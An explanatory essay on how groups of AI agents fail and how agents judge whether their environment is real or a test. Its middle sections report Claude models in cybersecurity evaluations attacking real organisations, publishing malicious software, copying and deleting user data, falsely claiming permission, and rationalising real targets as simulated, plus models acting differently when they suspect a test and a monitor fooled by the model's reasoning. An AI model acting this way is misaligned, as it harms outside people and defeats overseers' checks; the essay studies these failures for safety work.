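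Most of the failures in MAST don't require multiple agents. A single agent can repeat steps, act against its own reasoning or check its work badly. The two types that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3 percent of failures. MAST is therefore good evidence about how teams fail, but it doesn't show that most of their failures are system-level effects.

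MAST also leaves out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63 percent of the failure episodes it collected from the software site GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. In each team studied to build MAST, the agents worked under one orchestrator in a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only between agents with separate owners and private information, such as when an agent never discovers that another has a skill it needs.

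### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over further rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 such tasks with open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They compared the 3,211 failed trajectories that lasted more than one round with 500 successful ones.

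| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

The last row is partly true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from its error. The first two rows are more informative. Individual mistakes were equally common in failed and successful debates, so counting them would not have predicted which debates failed.

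Discussion helped on balance. When most agents were wrong at first, the group ended with the right answer about a third of the time, and when most were right at first, it ended with a wrong answer about 9 percent of the time. Some of this improvement could have come from agents simply thinking again. On ethical questions, discussion did more harm than good, overturning a correct majority in 12 percent of debates and correcting a wrong one in only 3 percent.

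Pitre and colleagues found that teams of copies of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover. They suggest that identical agents coordinate easily but share blind spots. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

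### Rules that agents break together

Agents in a company may each follow their own instructions and still together break a rule that applies to all of them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated workflows to study this and ran them 1,158 times with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one workflow, five service agents dealt with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company also capped the total the customer could receive.

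| Workflow | Failure | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 |
| Delegation | Restricted information reached someone without permission | 70 of 90 |
| Routing | A contract went to a reviewer who lacked the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |
| Handoffs | The customer's email misstated a discount's approval status | 38 of 150 |
| Review | The report wrongly blamed a supplier, as a powerful vice-president had claimed | 24 of 120 |

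The false blame appeared in 20 percent of reports when the vice-president made the claim about the supplier, but in only 1.7 percent when an intern made the same claim. In the delegation workflow, the specialist agent could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs.

No model was safest in every workflow. One leaked restricted information in only 11 percent of its delegation runs but sent 88 percent of its contracts to the wrong reviewer. The samples were small, with as few as six runs per model in the compensation workflow. The researchers designed the workflows to bring out these failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in real companies.

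Ma and colleagues then repaired the workflows without changing the models. For example, they made the system pass on the requester's permissions with each delegated request. In 100 new runs with one model, the targeted failures occurred three times, all in the handoff workflow. The 100 runs used for the diagnosis had contained 44 such failures, but the researchers had selected those runs to include many failures, so the drop exaggerates the improvement. An automated audit of the repaired runs also reported 30 other problems.

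### A market that rewards speed

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets in which customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. An order counted as a success only if it included everything the customer wanted, and the customer benefited more if the price was lower.

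With good search results, the best models came close to the maximum total benefit. Longer lists led to worse choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many the search returned.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely choosing the third. A tester could find this bias by giving one agent three equivalent offers. At the system level, the bias could also change how businesses compete. Suppose the fastest of three equally good restaurants gets 80 percent of orders and the others get 10 percent each. A slower restaurant would gain far more by replying first than by improving its food. But if all three invest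 in speed, they divide the same orders as before, and each has spent money that could have gone into better meals.

Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race but did not observe one. The businesses in their experiment could not learn from past sales, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiment is good evidence that those models have the bias, which makes a race plausible.

### Theories of agent groups

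*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) argues that AI developers focus too much on individual models and therefore underestimate what groups of agents can do and the risks they pose. It proposes studying how agents interact with people, their environment and one another. Its main concept is functional agency, which a system has if it chooses actions towards a goal, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it meets only the first condition.

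The paper argues that a group can have more functional agency than its members. For instance, a booking agent that forgets every failed attempt could belong to a team that records failures in a shared log and avoids repeating them. The team would adapt even though no model in it had changed. The paper is a call for research. Its examples of worrying behaviour, such as a Claude model that acted differently under observation, mostly concern single models, so they are weak evidence about groups.

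A more direct example comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together in July 2026. Testing agents separately can therefore be misleading even when their developer never intended them to form a group.

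*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act consistently with one another, as when service agents together exceed a compensation cap. In conflict, agents harm one another by pursuing different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of others, as when sellers together keep prices high.

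The taxonomy also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, in which some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, such as errors spreading through connected agents;
- selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent, such as those that reply fastest;
- destabilising dynamics, such as the loop in the flash crash;
- commitment problems, in which agents can't make promises that others will trust;
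- emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack;
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks that exploit the presence of several agents.

A single case can fit more than one type of failure. The 40 booking agents are in conflict because they compete for seats. They also fail to coordinate, since all of them could book a seat if each held only one. The taxonomy is a useful checklist for designers, but it does not estimate how common or serious each risk is.

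### Would better models remove these failures?

Many of the reported failures look like design faults or mistakes by weak models, so a sceptic could expect better models to remove them, with no need for a special theory of groups. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, citing a team of agents whose success rate rose by as much as 15.6 percent when they redesigned it but kept the same model. This shows that design matters, but not that a better model would have failed to help. Their claim is a conjecture, based largely on systems that used GPT-4o and other models of that period.

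The results from *EAIR* partly support the sceptic. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the compensation cap in a third of its runs, while several other models broke it every time. But it leaked restricted information in two thirds of its delegation runs. The repaired delegation workflow had no leaks in 20 runs. A failure that a redesign can fix is still a system-level effect, because the definition concerns where the failure becomes visible.

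Coordination failures are also older than language models. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that earlier research on groups of software agents identified communication design and coordination overhead as central problems. Language models changed how these problems arise. For example, agents can misread roles described in ordinary language.

A better model can make agents' failures more correlated if they all adopt it. Suppose ten agents attempt each task using ten different models, each of which fails independently 5 percent of the time. They then all switch to the best model available, which fails 2 percent of the time. The average number of failures per task falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But if the ten copies always fail together, the chance that all ten fail on a task rises from about 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 50.

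Better models should also accept fewer errors from other agents, which lowers q. However, if each error reaches n agents, the expected total grows without limit once q reaches 1/n. If a company uses its better models to build larger groups, in which each message reaches 20 agents instead of four, that threshold falls from 25 percent to 5 percent.

Whether a better model helps depends partly on what the agents lacked. In the compensation workflow, the agents could look up earlier payments but did so less often under pressure, so a more careful model should exceed the cap less often. The booking agents cannot see how many held seats will go unsold, or make other agents release them. A more skilled agent might place its holds sooner, whereas the airline could solve the problem by limiting each traveller to one held seat.

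## Not knowing whether the environment is real or a test

An agent can also be unsure whether it is in a real environment or a test, and so whether its actions have consequences outside the test. The flight-booking agent might see seat 14C listed as free on a page that could be the airline's or a copy its developer built for testing. It can know everything the page shows and still not know whether pressing "book" will charge a real traveller. This is different from uncertainty about the state of the environment, such as whether the seat is free.

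A modeller could treat whether the environment is a test as a hidden part of the state, but it is unusually hard for the agent to detect because testers try to make the test environment show exactly what the real one would. If they succeed, the agent can't learn which environment it is in by observing more, so it keeps its initial belief, which comes from its instructions and training.

An environment can also be partly simulated and partly real. A simulated company network may have a working connection to the real internet, so an agent that correctly believes it is in a test can still harm people outside it.

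### Four incidents in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) had described three of them in July. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

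| Model | What it said about the outside systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Entered an outside organisation's system, then stopped |
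| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They were real but part of the exercise | Copied a company's user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's data |

Mythos 5 correctly recognised that the company network in its exercise was simulated, but then applied the same conclusion to the real internet. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, but decided it was simulated, partly because the clocks showed 2026, which was the actual year. When security scanners installed the software, it took them for scripted actors.

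After its target machine shut down automatically, the internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real website with real users. It assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise because the site was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. When researchers later asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

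The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic has examined this incident only briefly.

### Changing what the model sees

To find out what drove these actions, Anthropic's researchers used resampling. They went back to a chosen point in a trajectory, edited what the model had seen, and reran it many times from there.

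When signs of a real system were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Yet it still acted outside the test's boundary in about 45 percent of reruns, much as before. Telling it directly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22 percent of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

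The research model's decision to stop was fragile. When rerun from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading to the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, but it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

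Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to being told that access was not allowed. It acted against the company's site in 69 percent of unedited reruns and in 67 percent after the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. The record made little difference because Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the target was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

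A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked better when it was recent. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action partly because it has already started. Such an effect would also limit what the reruns can show, because they begin with the model's earlier misconduct already in its context.

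### Was the reasoning biased?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way during the incident. For the research model, which had at least debated whether the system was real, the figures were 66 and 31 percent.

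Some of that gap could be reasonable, because the model in the incident had been told it was offline and the copies had not. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be 97 percent sure. After five independent observations of this kind, it should be 71 percent sure that the system is real. The agent could resist this only by arguing that the observations were not independent, since one very faithful replica would produce all of them. The research model reached roughly that conclusion.

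Other findings are harder to explain without bias. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of its answers to researchers' questions. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when Mythos 5 published the software, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27 percent versus 13 percent). Tools for reading the model's internal activity found hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

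Similar reasoning appeared when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Its actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, while describing the maintainer as a "persona".

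*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation of that run for the institute. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in 90 percent of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured simulation. This pattern alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so bad arguments would tend to support the wrong answer anyway. But Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, which suggests that the cause was not a lack of ability.

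In the same investigation, the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 simulated reruns. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 reruns.

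### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was cautiously optimistic because the model that had stopped by itself was the newest of the three.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. The 5.5 percent result also undermines the hopeful reading of the research model's decision to stop. The configuration mistake is still part of the explanation, because none of these models could have reached outside systems if the test had been properly isolated.

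The detailed evidence on the four incidents comes mainly from Anthropic, which trained the models, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, with access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents.

### When a small doubt should stop an agent

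An agent can be fairly sure that it is in a simulation and still be wrong to act. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 point, the action would cause harm worth 1,000 points in the real world, and the agent is 95 percent confident that nothing is real. The expected value of acting is

1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49

Stopping is worth 0, so the agent should stop. Acting becomes worthwhile only when the agent is more than 99.9 percent confident that it is in a simulation. To raise its confidence from 95 percent to that level, it would need evidence about 53 times as likely in a simulation as in reality, and a realistic test provides little such evidence. The operator's answer could provide it. An answer certain to be correct would be worth up to 0.95 points, because the agent could then finish the task in the 95 percent of cases where this is safe.

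In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When researchers asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent, or less. Even at 1 percent, the expected value in this example is −9, so the case against publishing the software holds even if the model didn't know the internet was real.

An agent that is unsure whether its environment is real should therefore act as if it is. An agent that follows this rule never takes an action that would be unacceptable if the consequences were real, so it has no reason to convince itself that it is in a simulation.

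The rule has drawbacks, however. A test of hacking ability works only if the model attacks its simulated targets. A model that refused would appear less capable than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards. Simulations also let agents learn from mistakes that would be expensive on a real system. A booking agent working in a copy of the airline's site, for instance, should be free to buy and cancel a thousand seats to learn how the fees work.

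A narrower rule avoids most of these drawbacks. The agent acts freely on systems the operator has listed as part of the exercise and treats everything else as real. It then doesn't have to work out whether the internet is a replica. This rule could have worked even though Anthropic's prompt was wrong about internet access, but it requires a list, which the prompts lacked. The list should give exact addresses, since Opus 4.7 went wrong by matching a name.

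An agent that follows either rule also needs a way to end a task it can't complete. When researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Researchers later took the same partly trained model that became Mythos 5 and trained another version with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. On a scale of 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, but because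 both versions started from the same model, it is fairly good evidence that such training helps.

### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, in which a model could finish the task only by going outside the task's stated limits. Another model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

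Anthropic advises caution about these rates. The model playing the environment was trying to provoke harm, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the tested model had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated in these tests, unlike in the incidents.

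Results from the AI Security Institute show how much the rates depend on the test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Anthropic's figures differ partly because Anthropic also counted lesser steps, such as faking an identity. In both studies, Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models tested. Neither study reliably estimates how often Opus 5 would cause harm in real use.

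### When a model suspects a test

A model's beliefs about a test can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks the environment isn't real, it may act more freely than it would in actual use, and the test will overstate how badly it behaves. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks it is being judged, in which case the test will understate the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both kinds of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for each of the other models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether it respects its limits, in only 2 percent of runs. The more recent Claude models raised it much more often and also misbehaved less, so the researchers can't tell how much of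 the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of test runs and always behaves well in those runs, but misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs overall. All the misconduct then comes from the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and it misbehaves in 10 percent of those. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate of misconduct there could be close to 10 percent.

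A tester could try to solve this by keeping only the runs where the model states no suspicion, but models don't always write down what they suspect. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its task had been for, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers, although it had raised the idea in only 2 percent of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. If 1 percent of an agent's tasks were simulations, and the agent labeled half of those and 0.76 percent of its real tasks as simulated, only about 40 percent of those labels would be correct. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says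 its environment is not real.

False claims of this kind can also mislead overseers. One of Anthropic's monitors, which used another model to review trajectories, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half.

### The limits of realistic tests

More realistic tests give models fewer clues that they are being tested. For example, language models write the messages from simulated people, and Anthropic notes that these messages can read like model output. A tester who fixes this will learn more about how the tested model would behave in real use.

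But when tests look exactly like the real world, a model may also mistake the real world for a test. If it has met convincing replicas in training, it has less reason to treat a convincing website as real. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulated. In some flawed training tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes and became less common as training went on.

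Making tests more realistic can also be dangerous, as the AI Security Institute's test of a model with access to the real internet shows. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Even perfectly realistic tests would not reduce the bias, since Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it explained away the evidence. A tester can instead vary what the model believes, as the resampling experiments did, and measure how much its behaviour changes. If a model leaves outside systems alone whether or not it thinks they are real, its mistakes about being in a test matter much less.

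## Whether an agent could know its environment completely

Some people argue that no agent could ever know its environment completely, meaning its present state, the rules by which it changes, and how every person and program in it will respond. This is a much stronger claim than that an agent can't tell a test from a real environment, which is only one missing fact. The arguments for it rest on the agent's limited size, the effect of its own forecasts, and the presence of other agents that are trying to predict it. Each argument proves something weaker than the full claim.

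### An agent smaller than its world

According to the size argument, an agent can't hold a complete model of the world because it is a physical part of that world. A complete model would have to distinguish every state the world can be in, and the agent's memory can store less than that requires. For example, a memory of 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 states, but eleven airline seats, each free or sold, have 2,048 possible states.

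*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. Bayesian updating, for example, normally assumes that the true environment is among the possibilities the agent started with. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

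If the truth is missing from the agent's list of possibilities, more data may not help. Suppose a fare rises at random on half of all days, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it rises on 40 percent of days or on 60 percent. Each rise multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each day without a rise divides them by 1.5. After 100 days, the number of days with a rise and the number without typically differ by about 10, which makes the agent about 98 percent sure of one of its hypotheses, although both are false. Given enough time, it will become just as sure of the other one, and it will keep switching forever.

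Javed and Sutton call the size argument the big world hypothesis. Their 2024 paper, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hypothesizes that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" and can neither perceive the full state nor represent the best action for every state. The Canadian research institute Amii's summary (2023) of an earlier talk by Javed adds that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. The hypothesis is an empirical claim about many problems, so a few small, well-understood environments don't refute it.

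Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. They model the world as a computer with unlimited memory that applies the same local rule everywhere, and the agent as a program running in a finite part of it. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. They prove that the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, and that it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour because its memory is finite. For instance, an agent with 10 bits of memory and no new input must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps.

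They also prove that an agent in such a world does worse if it ever stops learning, but this depends on the goal they give it, which they call interactivity. This goal rewards future behaviour that is complex but that the agent can learn to predict from its past. In the version they use for training, an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a booking agent has to keep learning to book well.

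### Short rules and narrow tasks

A complete model of anything with a pattern can be smaller than the thing itself, contrary to what the size argument assumes. The rule of the Game of Life fits in one sentence, although the grid is infinite. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the theory of AIXI, assumes that the real world also follows simple rules that can be described very briefly, even though the noise in an agent's observations cannot. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting conditions, but it would still be unable to work out most of what follows from them.

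In the Game of Life, the colour of one cell after one step depends on 9 cells. After two steps it depends on 25, and after 100 steps on 40,401. Even an agent that knows the rule perfectly would have to observe more of the grid to predict further ahead.

Patterns in the environment also reduce the storage an agent needs for its beliefs. A flight with 200 seats has 2²⁰⁰ possible arrangements of free and sold seats, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Recording the actual arrangement takes only 200 bits, but a belief state with a separate probability for every arrangement would not fit on any computer. If the seats sell independently, the agent needs only 200 probabilities, one for each seat. Because families book adjacent seats, sales are not fully independent, and these 200 probabilities only approximate the full belief state.

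*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more hopeful Platonic representation hypothesis, under which large models trained on different data converge on the same description of reality. If that is right, agents trained in a good enough learned simulator should be able to act in the real world without further training. Neither hypothesis has been proved, and which one is right may depend on the environment.

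Another objection to the size argument is that a task may need few facts. An agent booking seat 14C has to know whether the seat is free, what it costs and whether the payment will go through, but not who is sitting in 15C. This objection works for narrow tasks. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, because its choices contain all the information needed to simulate that environment.

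The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and observing what it does. Suppose a tester lets an agent choose whether to aim for at least k successes in its next 100 payments or for fewer than k. If a competent agent prefers the first target up to k = 70 and the second above that, the tester can infer from these choices that the transition probability for a successful payment is about 70 percent.

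The theorem assumes a finite, fully visible environment and an agent that doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the last two assumptions and extends the result to less general agents, though the model that can be recovered from an agent that randomises is less accurate. Combined with the size argument, these results imply that an agent in a world too large for it to model can't be competent at everything. It can know enough to book flights but not enough for most other goals it might be given. The results concern the environment's rules rather than its current state, so an agent with a perfect model of how quickly seats sell could still not know whether seat 14C has sold.

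### A forecast that defeats itself

In the second argument, the agent has unlimited memory and computing power. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a forecaster that has to announce in advance which of two options somebody will choose. Suppose a traveller choosing between a window seat and an aisle seat hears the forecast and always takes the other seat. Every possible forecast is then wrong. This requires neither free will nor chance, and a very short computer program could do the same.

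But the forecaster can still know what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers point out that if the forecaster always answers "window" when it can't find a correct answer, anyone who knows this, including the forecaster, can work out that the traveller will take the aisle seat. The forecaster could write "aisle" down and seal it in an envelope. The argument proves only that some correct forecasts can't be announced, not that nobody can have them. For an agent, though, keeping a forecast private is hard when its actions reveal it. If it buys ten seats because it expects a shortage, other buyers can see what it expects.

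A related problem limits what an agent can know about itself. An agent that compares its options by their expected value can't start out certain which one it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. If it is already certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so calculating that option's expected value means dividing by zero. They also describe a program that takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. That statement is true in formal logic only because the program never takes the $10.

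Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that no forecaster inside the world could have the information the paradox requires. In Newtonian physics, any collection of facts about the past is compatible with different futures, because something outside the collection might also exert a force. The facts determine the future only when combined with the fact that nothing has been left out, which an agent could not establish even by observing forever.

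Relativity limits what an agent can know about its future. An event here one second from now can depend on anything within about 300,000 kilometres, and light from the edge of that region arrives only as the second ends. The same is true in the Game of Life, where influence travels one cell per step, so an agent in the grid can't read all the cells that will determine its surroundings before they take effect. An agent therefore can't be certain about the future, but it can still make good forecasts of things like flight prices, because very little of what lies 300,000 kilometres away affects them.

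### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most public forecasts address many people, and these are easier to get right than a forecast addressed to one person determined to defy it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper on election polls by Herbert Simon from the same year argued against the view that social scientists can't make correct public predictions. Simon allowed for both voters who prefer the underdog and voters who prefer the likely winner.

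*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the argument that a public forecast can be correct even if it affects the outcome. Let P be the announced forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows. A correct forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*, called a fixed point. One always exists if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly. Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so the difference R(P) − P must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1.

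Suppose an airport app forecasts the share of passengers who will arrive early, and passengers avoid whichever period it says will be busy. If the forecast share is P, the actual share is 1.2 − 1.5P, limited to the range 0 to 1. The forecast is correct when P = 1.2 − 1.5P, which gives P = 1.2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.48, or 48 percent.

The app wouldn't find this number by announcing each day's result as the next day's forecast. Passengers respond so strongly that its forecasts would swing more and more widely, like the fare forecasts that never settled under retraining. Repeatedly halving the range works better. A forecast of 50 percent is too high, because 45 percent arrive early. The next forecast, 25 percent, is too low, because 82.5 percent arrive early. Forecasts of 37.5, 43.75 and 46.9 percent are also too low, so the number is between 46.9 and 50. This takes five days, and it assumes that passengers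 respond in the same way throughout, even after the 25 percent forecast turned out so wrong.

The theorem requires a continuous response, so it doesn't cover the traveller who defies every forecast, whose response jumps from one option to the other. In a crowd, such jumps can average out. Suppose 1,000 people each arrive early only if the forecast share of early arrivals is below a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If the forecast is P, about 1 − P of them arrive early, so a forecast of 50 percent is correct to within about a tenth of a percentage point. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) concludes more generally that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version.

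Palacio-Vera objects that a correct forecast may exist even if nobody can find it. The forecaster has to know R, which depends partly on how much people believe the forecast. If half the airport's passengers ignore the app, and 60 percent of that half always arrive early, the correct forecast moves from 48 to about 51.4 percent. An app with a wrong estimate of its own credibility would therefore announce the wrong number, even if the rest of its model were correct.

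There can also be more than one forecast that would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera considers groups in which everyone does what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. Depositors withdraw their money if they believe a forecast that everyone will, and leave it in the bank if they believe a forecast that nobody will. A perfect record of forecasting such a group is therefore evidence that people trust the forecaster, but not that the forecaster understands banks.

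### Agents that try to predict each other

The third argument concerns agents that learn about each other. An agent that uses Bayes' rule starts with a set of policies that the other agent might have, each with a probability. Updating multiplies those probabilities, so a policy that starts at zero stays at zero. So the agent can learn the other's real policy only if it gave that policy some probability at the start, which game theorists call a grain of truth. But each agent chooses its policy as the best response to its own beliefs. For both to have a grain of truth, the set of policies they consider has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

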